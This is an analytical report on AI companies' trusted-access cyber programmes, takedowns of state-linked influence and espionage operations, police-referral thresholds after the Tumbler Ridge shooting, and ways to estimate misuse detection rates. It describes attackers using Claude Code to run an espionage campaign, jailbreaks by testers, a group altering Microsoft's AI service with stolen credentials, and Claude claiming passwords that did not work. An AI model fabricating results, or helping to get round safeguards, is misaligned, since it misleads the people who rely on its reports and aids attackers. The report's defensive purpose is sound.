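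OpenAI would consider the firm for Daybreak Red and sends companies that serve customers to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight among the possible safeguards. Access to the model stays with the partner.

An impostor's false name should fail the ID check, but a false career is harder to catch. Anthropic prefers public registries and certificates to material that applicants supply themselves, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. False careers are a realistic concern. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a hacker who had raided South Korean banks asked an AI assistant for a security researcher's CV listing the results of the raids. Such a CV should carry little weight in a Red Team review.

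Someone who gives their real name and lies only about their purpose might be approved for Defense Access or Blue, since neither company can check intentions directly. Both programmes limit the damage by reserving their most permissive access for organisations, where a liar would have to falsify more documents and involve more people. The worst case is a dishonest employee of a genuine testing firm, because all the firm's documents would be true and Red Team Access blocked nothing in Anthropic's test.

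### What a verified identity is worth

Under Anthropic's usage policy, whether a test is allowed depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. Verification instead checks whether the applicant is the kind of organisation that normally gets such agreement. An in-house team promises that someone will approve each test, and a small firm can show last year's contract, but neither proves that the system's owner has agreed to a particular test.

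Verification is still far better evidence than a sentence in a prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people want help with exploits and 1,000 of them are malicious. A provider that helps everyone helps all 1,000 malicious users, while one that blocks everyone turns away 999,000 legitimate users. If 60% of legitimate users and 2% of malicious ones pass verification, the provider helps 599,400 legitimate users and 20 malicious ones. A text classifier is unlikely to come close to that at any threshold. The 20 may be unusually dangerous, though, because people who prepare well enough to pass a review are probably better attackers than those who don't try.

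Verification also makes later enforcement easier. Someone banned from a programme needs a new identity to return, while a banned ordinary user might need only a new email address. Verification also reliably links accounts to people, which helps investigators when a user splits work across many accounts. These benefits apply only inside the programme, and people who want help with harmless-looking pieces of a project can keep using ordinary accounts.

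Anthropic's main argument for restricted access is that safeguards aren't yet good enough to replace it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. Fable 5 followed in June with safeguards that blocked even requests for secure code, which supports the claim that safeguards weren't precise enough.

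The benefits look substantial. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey.

However, finding flaws is only part of security. A VulnCheck researcher cited by The Hacker News examined 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. Two days after merging the programmes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figures also come mostly from organisations Anthropic had selected, so they are weak evidence of the value of admitting individuals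 or small firms.

### Who gets left out

A company that controls access to the best tools influences which defenders succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that by early June it had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios also says that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. That income gives them less reason to look for a solution that would make restricting access unnecessary, though it doesn't mean the risk is invented.

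The rules for Red Team Access favour established firms. A skilled tester who opened a one-person business last month lacks the required year of registration and second certified colleague, and would have to wait or join a larger company. The business could still qualify with a strong credential, such as recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw.

Foreign researchers face limits that have little to do with their conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and the US government takes part in reviewing Anthropic's top tier. The June order went much further, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an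 analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Nationality is poor evidence of purpose, and excluding a country's researchers leaves the systems they protect less secure.

Both companies have responded with money and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and elsewhere. Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. The free scans address exclusion particularly well, because volunteers can benefit from the model's abilities without access to a less restricted model, but they don't help an independent researcher who wants to investigate something else.

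### Delay and mistakes

Verification can take less than a day. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under the older single-level system. A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but very long for a hospital during a cyberattack, so security teams have good reason to apply before they need access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

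OpenAI gives users less recourse. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that a technical fault in verification led it to remove Blue access from some individuals who had done nothing wrong. The company apologised, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting access back.

### Privacy and stolen accounts

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says that specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters. It is right about the surveillance, but Defense members keep most of the filters. Security work is also unusually sensitive. A retained conversation might describe an unpatched vulnerability in a client's network, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the archive.

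Identity documents create a similar risk. Kolas (2026) argues in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that collections of passports, licences and selfies attract hackers. The paper is about age checks, but a database of security researchers' passports may be an even better target. But these programmes collect documents only from people who choose to apply, which limits the risk, whereas age checks can affect every user of a service.

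Avis fears that identity checks for specialists will eventually become checks for everyone. She notes that CrowdStrike traced the bank hacker without an ID check, through files he had left open on the internet. This is a fair argument that identity registers aren't necessary for catching criminals, but a weaker one against trusted access, whose main purpose is to decide who gets dangerous help.

A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. An intruder using a stolen Red Team login would look to the provider like a respected firm doing its usual work, which is why the login rules are strict. On its own developer console, Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized members to turn off API keys, which thieves already trade, and from December 15, 2026, Defense members can't use them there either. Security keys and phishing-resistant logins make remote theft much harder,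 but they don't stop an intruder who controls a computer after its owner has logged in.

### Why biology is harder

Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged in every tier. Anthropic wants to restrict its strongest biology capabilities to verified users too, but legitimacy is harder to establish in biology. A system owner's permission largely settles whether a penetration test is legitimate, but nobody can give that kind of permission for research that might make a virus more dangerous to the public. A biology programme could check a scientist's employer, laboratory and safety approvals. These checks would keep out most amateurs, but might still have admitted the well-meaning scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

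## Exposing state-linked operations and sharing what is found

Most of the government hackers and propagandists whom AI companies have exposed used ordinary accounts and hid who or where they were. Closing those accounts is only a first step, because most of a state-linked operation runs on services that the AI company doesn't control.

### What a takedown removes

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia and were used to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), AI-generated social media posts led investigators to the institute's website. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI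 checked 36 of the site's articles and found 34 elsewhere online, some under other authors' names. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and none of the articles came from it. OpenAI could therefore close the accounts that advertised the institute, but not the institute's website or the linked Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It also couldn't work out how the Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

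In a full takedown, the company closes the accounts, warns any victims, and gives other companies and governments indicators, which are traces such as web addresses and account names that help them recognise the operation. It may also publish what it found. Anthropic could ban the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, but it could not remove the sites, which were on someone else's servers. It therefore published an identifier that all the sites shared, so that other companies could recognise them as one network.

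Sometimes another company can remove parts of an operation that an AI company can't. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for a case called "No Bell", in which a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and posts about African politics. OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Facebook pages that carried the posts. But neither company could remove the articles that the operation had placed on African news websites.

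### Two espionage campaigns

Shutting down an espionage operation does not recover the data it has stolen. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign it calls GTG-1002. The attackers had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a ten-day investigation during which the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and worked with the authorities.

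Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the 30 or so targets, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations. This large exaggeration shows how easily a threat report's findings can be distorted when others repeat them.

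The Stack quoted Anthropic as having "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the company's full report doesn't set out the evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of it to CyberScoop. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

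The working hours are weak evidence, since they would fit many employers in the region and a careful impostor could copy them. The overlap with known infrastructure is probably much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested they wanted the US government to notice. That is possible, but they may just have thought Claude was the best tool.

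The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI ran much of the operation, and the human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows.

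Anthropic published indicators that potential victims can use to search their own systems for signs of this group. But when security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Indicators tied to particular files may therefore go out of date quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it warned the targeted organisations.

This case has better outside support than GTG-1002. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests. Yet Anthropic links this group to Midnight Blizzard more cautiously than it links GTG-1002 to China. How confidently an attribution is worded therefore isn't a good guide to how much of the evidence readers can check.

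### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

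OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The refusal may have done little to hinder the campaign, but OpenAI learned about it in detail because the user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. These reports described 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. On one occasion, according to the user, operators disguised as US immigration officials warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

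Reports written for a superior are a risky source, since the people who write them have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI tested some of the claims against public material, and the matches vary in strength:

- The user wrote that the campaign had launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found this rare phrase on several platforms from late October, next to memes on the themes of the plan. This is strong evidence, because few outsiders could have known about the hashtag.
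- The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian. Such a campaign did take place in August 2023, but Voice of America's Chinese service reported on it that October, so the user could have learned of it from the news.
- The user took credit for restrictions on another dissident's X account. The account was indeed restricted, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the operators had caused this.

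The campaign against Takaichi attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. In another report, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. These figures are more believable than the boasts because the user had no obvious reason to invent such a poor result.

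Low audience numbers are a weaker guide to the harm done by attacks on dissidents, because someone who receives threats or reads their own fake obituary can suffer even if nobody else sees the material.

### The Breakout Scale

Companies usually rate how far an influence operation spread with a scale that Ben Nimmo, a disinformation researcher who later joined OpenAI, designed at the Brookings Institution. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, wanted a measure that relied on observable data, because investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve. The scale has six categories:

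| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities who repeat the message |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale measures where a message spread, not how many people saw or believed it. OpenAI put "No Bell" at the low end of Category Four because news websites had published its articles, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. The operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. A content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar rated lower, at the top of Category Three, although one of its tweets had over 150,000 views. This ranking is defensible because an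 article gains credibility from the news site that publishes it.

The Rybar case also offers a rough test of how much AI-written text adds to an operation's reach. One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most-read tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-read had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since all the tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI.

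Companies don't always apply the scale consistently, so a difference of one category between two reports means little. Anthropic put the Malaysian election platform in Category Two because it ran on several platforms without reaching real communities. It put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three, although it had no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the channels and accounts that carried them. OpenAI put two Chinese campaigns in Category One, which covers activity on a single platform, even though it had described posts from one of them on several.

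The paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral better than those that don't need a large audience. One example is GTG-84002, an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but it also wrote testimony for two people to read to the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic rated it Category Three for its social media activity, but the testimony could have mattered more than all the posts if it had changed a few diplomats' minds.

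Anthropic's account of this case isn't entirely consistent either. In its overview of trends, the company describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

### How three companies report

OpenAI mostly publishes detailed accounts of individual operations and tries to match what users generated with posts on other websites. Anthropic publishes similar accounts but covers a wider range of harms, including weapons and surveillance, and includes indicators in many of its cases.

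Google organises its reports around attackers' techniques and usually gives each group only a few sentences. In May 2026, for instance, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a network of devices. The network was probably meant to hide where the group's attacks came from. Google inferred this from the program's settings, which suited an anonymity network better than an ordinary VPN. Google doesn't say in this passage whether Gemini refused any requests or what happened to the accounts.

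Google partly makes up for this brevity because it owns Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins at victims' premises. It can therefore find AI misuse that doesn't appear in its own model's logs. In the same report, Google described criminals who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack. Google had high confidence that they had found and exploited the flaw with an AI model, but it didn't believe the model was Gemini. Their code had features typical of AI-written programs, such as textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

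Basic facts are missing from most of the cases:

| Case | How the company found it | What the model refused | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Sustained activity triggered detection | No specific refusal given | Chinese state-sponsored group, high confidence |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | "Consistent with" reports on Midnight Blizzard |
| Takaichi campaign (OpenAI) | Not given | Planning the campaign | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement |
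| Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Investigation of AI-generated posts | Not given | Operators "very likely" in Russia, no organisation named |
| APT27 (Google) | Not given | Not given | Group linked to China |

Companies have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret, since attackers read these reports too. But without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company found an operation through its own monitoring or from a tip.

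### Reading threat reports as evidence

The companies also decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic writes that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many investigations it left out. The reports are good evidence that a particular kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is or whether it is growing.

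Influence operations may also look less successful than they are, because companies can only report the ones they catch. Most of the published operations reached few real people, and Anthropic says it stopped several before they could build an audience. An operation that no company catches could have a much larger audience and wouldn't appear in the reports.

The companies also have an interest in how readers react to what they publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) exposed two groups of accounts, likely in China. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres for AI were raising household electricity bills. The other criticised US technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI connected the second group to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data.

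OpenAI needs many more data centres, so it benefits if people associate complaints about them with Beijing. The company acknowledges that the debate is legitimate, that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and that they had hardly any effect. Some of the posts linked to real news stories about electricity prices. The report supports the claim that Chinese operators joined the debate, but it is not evidence either way on whether data centres raise electricity bills.

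The evidence for a link to the X network is circumstantial but makes one plausible. Accounts from both sets promoted the same posts, sometimes within hours of each other, and the accounts that quoted one particular post were all created in late 2025. OpenAI says it couldn't establish which institution the second group worked for.

A company's account can be true even when the company has an interest in telling it. Statements that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's admission that its safeguards let through many requests for Iranian surveillance software, deserve more trust than those that flatter it. Independent support matters even more. For example, Anthropic's findings about the surveillance vendor S2T closely match one of the vendor's brochures, which journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files three years earlier.

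### The complaints of November 2025

Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report as soon as it appeared. A security consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". He objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described.

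Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know what the AI had added. The report didn't make clear which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. It also left out how often people had to step in and how reliable Claude's work was.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others it has information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to publish them. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, because those organisations could act on the information. But a small company or hospital without such an agreement doesn't get the indicators, and independent researchers can't check Anthropic's account.

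Publishing indicators lets attackers see which of their servers and accounts investigators have found, so they can replace them. This is less of a problem once the investigation is over and the attackers know they have lost their accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for many of its cases, including GTG-20006. A list of addresses is less useful for answering Easterly's questions. Defenders would learn much more about how far AI has changed such attacks from a count of failed attempts and human interventions, which would reveal little about how Anthropic detects them.

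### Sharing between companies

Much of the sharing happens privately between two companies that already know about a case. OpenAI's tip about returning users led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets, and Meta's lead started OpenAI's "No Bell" investigation. Social media companies and AI companies make useful partners because an AI company may see an operation's plan and drafts, while a social network sees which accounts post the content and who responds.

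The industry also has a more formal channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. With a standing agreement, lawyers don't have to negotiate what a company may disclose each time an investigator finds something.

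The forum includes only some AI companies, so an operation can move to a model from a company outside it, or to an open-weight model on its own computers. The user behind the Takaichi campaign described provincial teams experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which they ran locally. Warnings between American companies would not affect that work.

Private sharing also has few outside checks to stop one company's mistake from spreading to others. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing their evidence and how confident they are in it, instead of just a name, and by requiring the recipient to investigate before banning anyone. Anthropic did this in the Kenyan case, where the tip started an internal investigation.

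### Taking operators to court

A company that wants to do more than close accounts on its own service can go to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. The group had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service, altered what the service would do, and resold the access. Its customers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

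The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, something the company could not have done by banning accounts. The seizure led members of the group to speculate about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

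Lawsuits work less well against governments than against commercial schemes like Storm-2139. A court can take away a state-backed group's website if it can enforce an order against the company that registers or hosts the site, but it usually can't enforce one against the people behind the site. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents with fake accounts and disrupting their livestreams. Two years later, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement was still reporting on the same kinds of tactics.

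### When a company should call the police

Companies share information about foreign spies with governments fairly readily. They have a harder time deciding when to report an individual who may be planning violence. Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", a phrase that specifies no threshold. OpenAI's threshold came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Canada.

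On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal first reported the ban, and OpenAI confirmed it. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, the account's messages included troubling descriptions of violent scenarios.

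In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reported that the company confirmed its staff had considered a referral.

OpenAI decided against a police referral because it hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning". 1News (2026) reported that its threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm highly critical of OpenAI, and its account relies on press reports.

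OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The company also met with provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting arranged before it. The provincial government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI didn't mention its concerns about the attacker at that meeting.

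The attacker had also opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had publicly named the suspect. When a company bans someone without reporting them, it loses its best way to see whether a vague threat is becoming a plan, and if it misses the replacement account, nobody may be monitoring the person at all. In June, an attack that was eight months away might not have looked imminent under any reasonable definition.

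After ministers described a meeting with OpenAI in Ottawa as "disappointing", the company overhauled its safety protocols. Its representative Ann O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the banned account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The account's contents hadn't changed, so OpenAI was in effect admitting that its old threshold had been too high for this case. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find grounds to act and stay involved for months.

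One argument against reporting more people is that attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations and that ten of their owners would go on to attack someone. If a police visit prevented one attack in five, reporting everyone would prevent two attacks, but it would also send officers to 9,990 people who were never going to attack anyone.

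Some of those 9,990 people would be writing crime fiction or describing frightening thoughts that they had no wish to act on. Many people would accept these visits if every one were a calm conversation, but OpenAI argued that unannounced officers could cause a young person "distress", and an armed response to someone in a mental health crisis can end much worse. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will also stop talking to it about violent thoughts, including those whom it might have persuaded to get help.

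BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the problem as balancing public safety against protection from surveillance by companies and governments. Lowering the threshold for reporting affects both, since staff would have to read more private conversations to decide which to report. A fair compromise would drop the requirement of an imminent plan but still require specific signs of danger, such as a named target or access to weapons. Trained people would review every referral.

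Any such rule also has to specify which police should receive the reports. ChatGPT and Claude have users in many countries, and some governments treat peaceful protest as a threat of violence. A company that automatically reported dangerous users to their local authorities could end up identifying dissidents to the same kind of security service that it bans for targeting them.

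## Measuring how much misuse is caught

OpenAI wrote in its letter to the Canadian minister that it already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the system missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Without the shooting, that account would probably still look like any other in OpenAI's records.

Every provider runs into this problem when it tries to work out its detection rate:

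detection rate = misuse caught / (misuse caught + misuse missed)

A company can count only the misuse it has caught, because the rest sits among ordinary conversations with nothing to mark it.

Reading a random sample of unflagged accounts doesn't help much, because misuse is so rare. In the earlier invented example, a provider with a million accounts caught about 86 of 100 malicious ones and missed 14. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would have only a 13% chance of including any of those 14. If reviewers read all 10,000 and found no misuse, they could be fairly confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 accounts were malicious. That would still allow for up to 300 undetected malicious accounts, so the provider's detection rate could be as low as 22%.

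### Test scores and real misuse

Companies publish many figures that resemble a detection rate. A classifier's score on a test set is the share of prepared examples it labels correctly, so the score depends on who prepared them. Anthropic reported a 99% figure for Fable 5's repaired safeguard, but it covered one known technique. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

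Tests by skilled attackers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours over several generations of models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak, possibly from the same exercise, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

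Neither kind of test measures the share of real misuse that a company catches. A company whose safeguards experts break within six hours may still catch 95% of real misuse if nearly all its malicious users are careless. Another company's safeguards could withstand every tester and still catch only 10%, because the testers ask for exploits while most of its malicious users write fake reviews.

### Planting test accounts

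A company can make up for the lack of records by creating some misuse itself. Contractors open accounts and behave like malicious customers without the enforcement team's knowledge. If the team finds 60 of 100 such accounts, its detection rate for that kind of behaviour is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points.

Estimating the detection rate for all misuse from these results is harder. Suppose the team catches 90% of the test accounts that imitate careless malicious users and 30% of those that imitate careful ones. The overall detection rate is 78% if four in five real malicious users are careless, but 42% if only one in five is. The company doesn't know the real mix, because it mostly catches the careless ones.

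The planted accounts also have to look ordinary. If they all use the same payment card, investigators may find them through the card without having to recognise the misuse. Contractors can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of, and they have to stop short of doing real damage.

A provider may also behave differently when it expects a test by an outside auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that companies can game fairness measures if they can anticipate the procedure, and that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. A provider that knew the month of an audit could put extra reviewers on duty. To guard against this, a few people outside the enforcement team, perhaps in the legal department, could hold a sealed list of the test accounts. Somebody at the company has to know about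 these accounts, or the company might report a contractor who is running the tests to the police.

Most published outside tests measure what AI systems produce. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran what it calls the first systematic audit of four major chatbot products, including ChatGPT and Claude, using hostile, multi-turn conversations. Abrar describes a test in which the Bangladeshi outlet Dismislab asked AI systems for images of identity cards in the name of a man it had invented. Such tests show what a malicious customer could get from a product. To measure account enforcement, testers would have to keep using the same accounts for weeks and record whether the company warned, restricted or banned them, and after how much misuse.

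### Searching old records again

A company can also estimate how much misuse a detector caught by running a better detector over the same conversations. Suppose the company's detector found 50 malicious accounts in March, and in April an improved detector found those 50 and another 70 in the same conversations. The old detector caught at most 50 of 120, or 42%, and a smaller share if the new detector also missed some.

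The search works only on data the company still has, so it excludes customers with zero data retention. The two detectors may also miss the same kinds of misuse, especially if engineers trained the new one on cases the old one caught.

Anthropic looked back through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It doesn't say how many it already knew about, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from the search. The search also started from activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions, so it might have missed a scientist who reached Claude through a reseller relay with no sign of an employer.

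Even with those numbers, a company could have a high detection rate for one rule and a low one for another across the same accounts. Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary civilian science, so they don't count as missed weapons work. Many may still have broken the regional rules, as the researchers in Anthropic's published biology cases did.

Detecting one case of misuse sometimes reveals many earlier cases that were missed. The blocked grant application for virus research led Anthropic to a platform of users whom its regional checks had evidently been missing.

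### Comparing internal finds with outside tips

Outside tips offer another way to estimate the total, similar to how ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that in one year a company's monitoring finds 200 operations. Journalists, researchers and other companies separately report 40, and 20 of those are among the 200. Monitoring has found half of the operations that outsiders came across. If it found half of all the others too, then:

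estimated total = 200 × 40 / 20 = 400

detection rate = 200 / 400 = 50%

Only operations that the company had found before the tip count towards the 20. Otherwise, every tip that led to a successful investigation would make the monitoring look more effective. With only 40 tips, chance also matters, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

A larger error arises when both sources notice the same conspicuous cases. Suppose there are really 1,000 operations, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are quiet:

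| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by monitoring | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Reported by outsiders | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Found by both | about 19 | about 1 | 20 |

The company would see the same numbers as before (200, 40 and 20) and calculate a detection rate of 50%, but the true rate is 20%. The estimate is too high because monitoring catches 80% of the conspicuous operations but only 5% of the quiet ones, and outsiders mostly report conspicuous ones. Calculating the rate separately for each kind would fix this, but the estimate for quiet operations would be nearly useless because the overlap includes only about one of them.

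A company can also underestimate its detection rate. If it bans an operator before anything appears online, outsiders have nothing to report, so the overlap between its cases and theirs will be too small.

Published reports don't contain the numbers this calculation needs. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found seven itself and two after tips from All Eyes on Wagner and OpenAI. Its detection rate could be lower than seven in nine, because the list omits operations that nobody found. The list also doesn't show whether outsiders reported any of the seven after Anthropic had found them. If the two tips were the only outside reports, Anthropic's monitoring had missed every operation that outsiders reported. But a company that caught half of all operations would miss both about a quarter of the time, so two tips are far too few to support an estimate.

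### How long operations run before discovery

Misuse that a company eventually catches may have continued for weeks, as it did with the hacktivist's stolen keys, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the bird flu researcher. The French advertising agency's fake newsrooms lasted longer. They published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites hadn't yet built a real audience. Audience size is a reasonable way to judge propaganda, but not a hacking campaign, which can do damage without an audience.

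The detection rate depends on how long operations last. If monitoring has a 20% chance of noticing an operation in any given week, it will catch 36% of operations that last two weeks (1 − 0.8²) and 89% of those that last ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Known cases will therefore include a disproportionate share of long operations, and a company could raise its detection rate just by waiting longer before counting. The average time to discovery also covers only operations that the company discovered, so one that has run unnoticed for two years doesn't raise the average.

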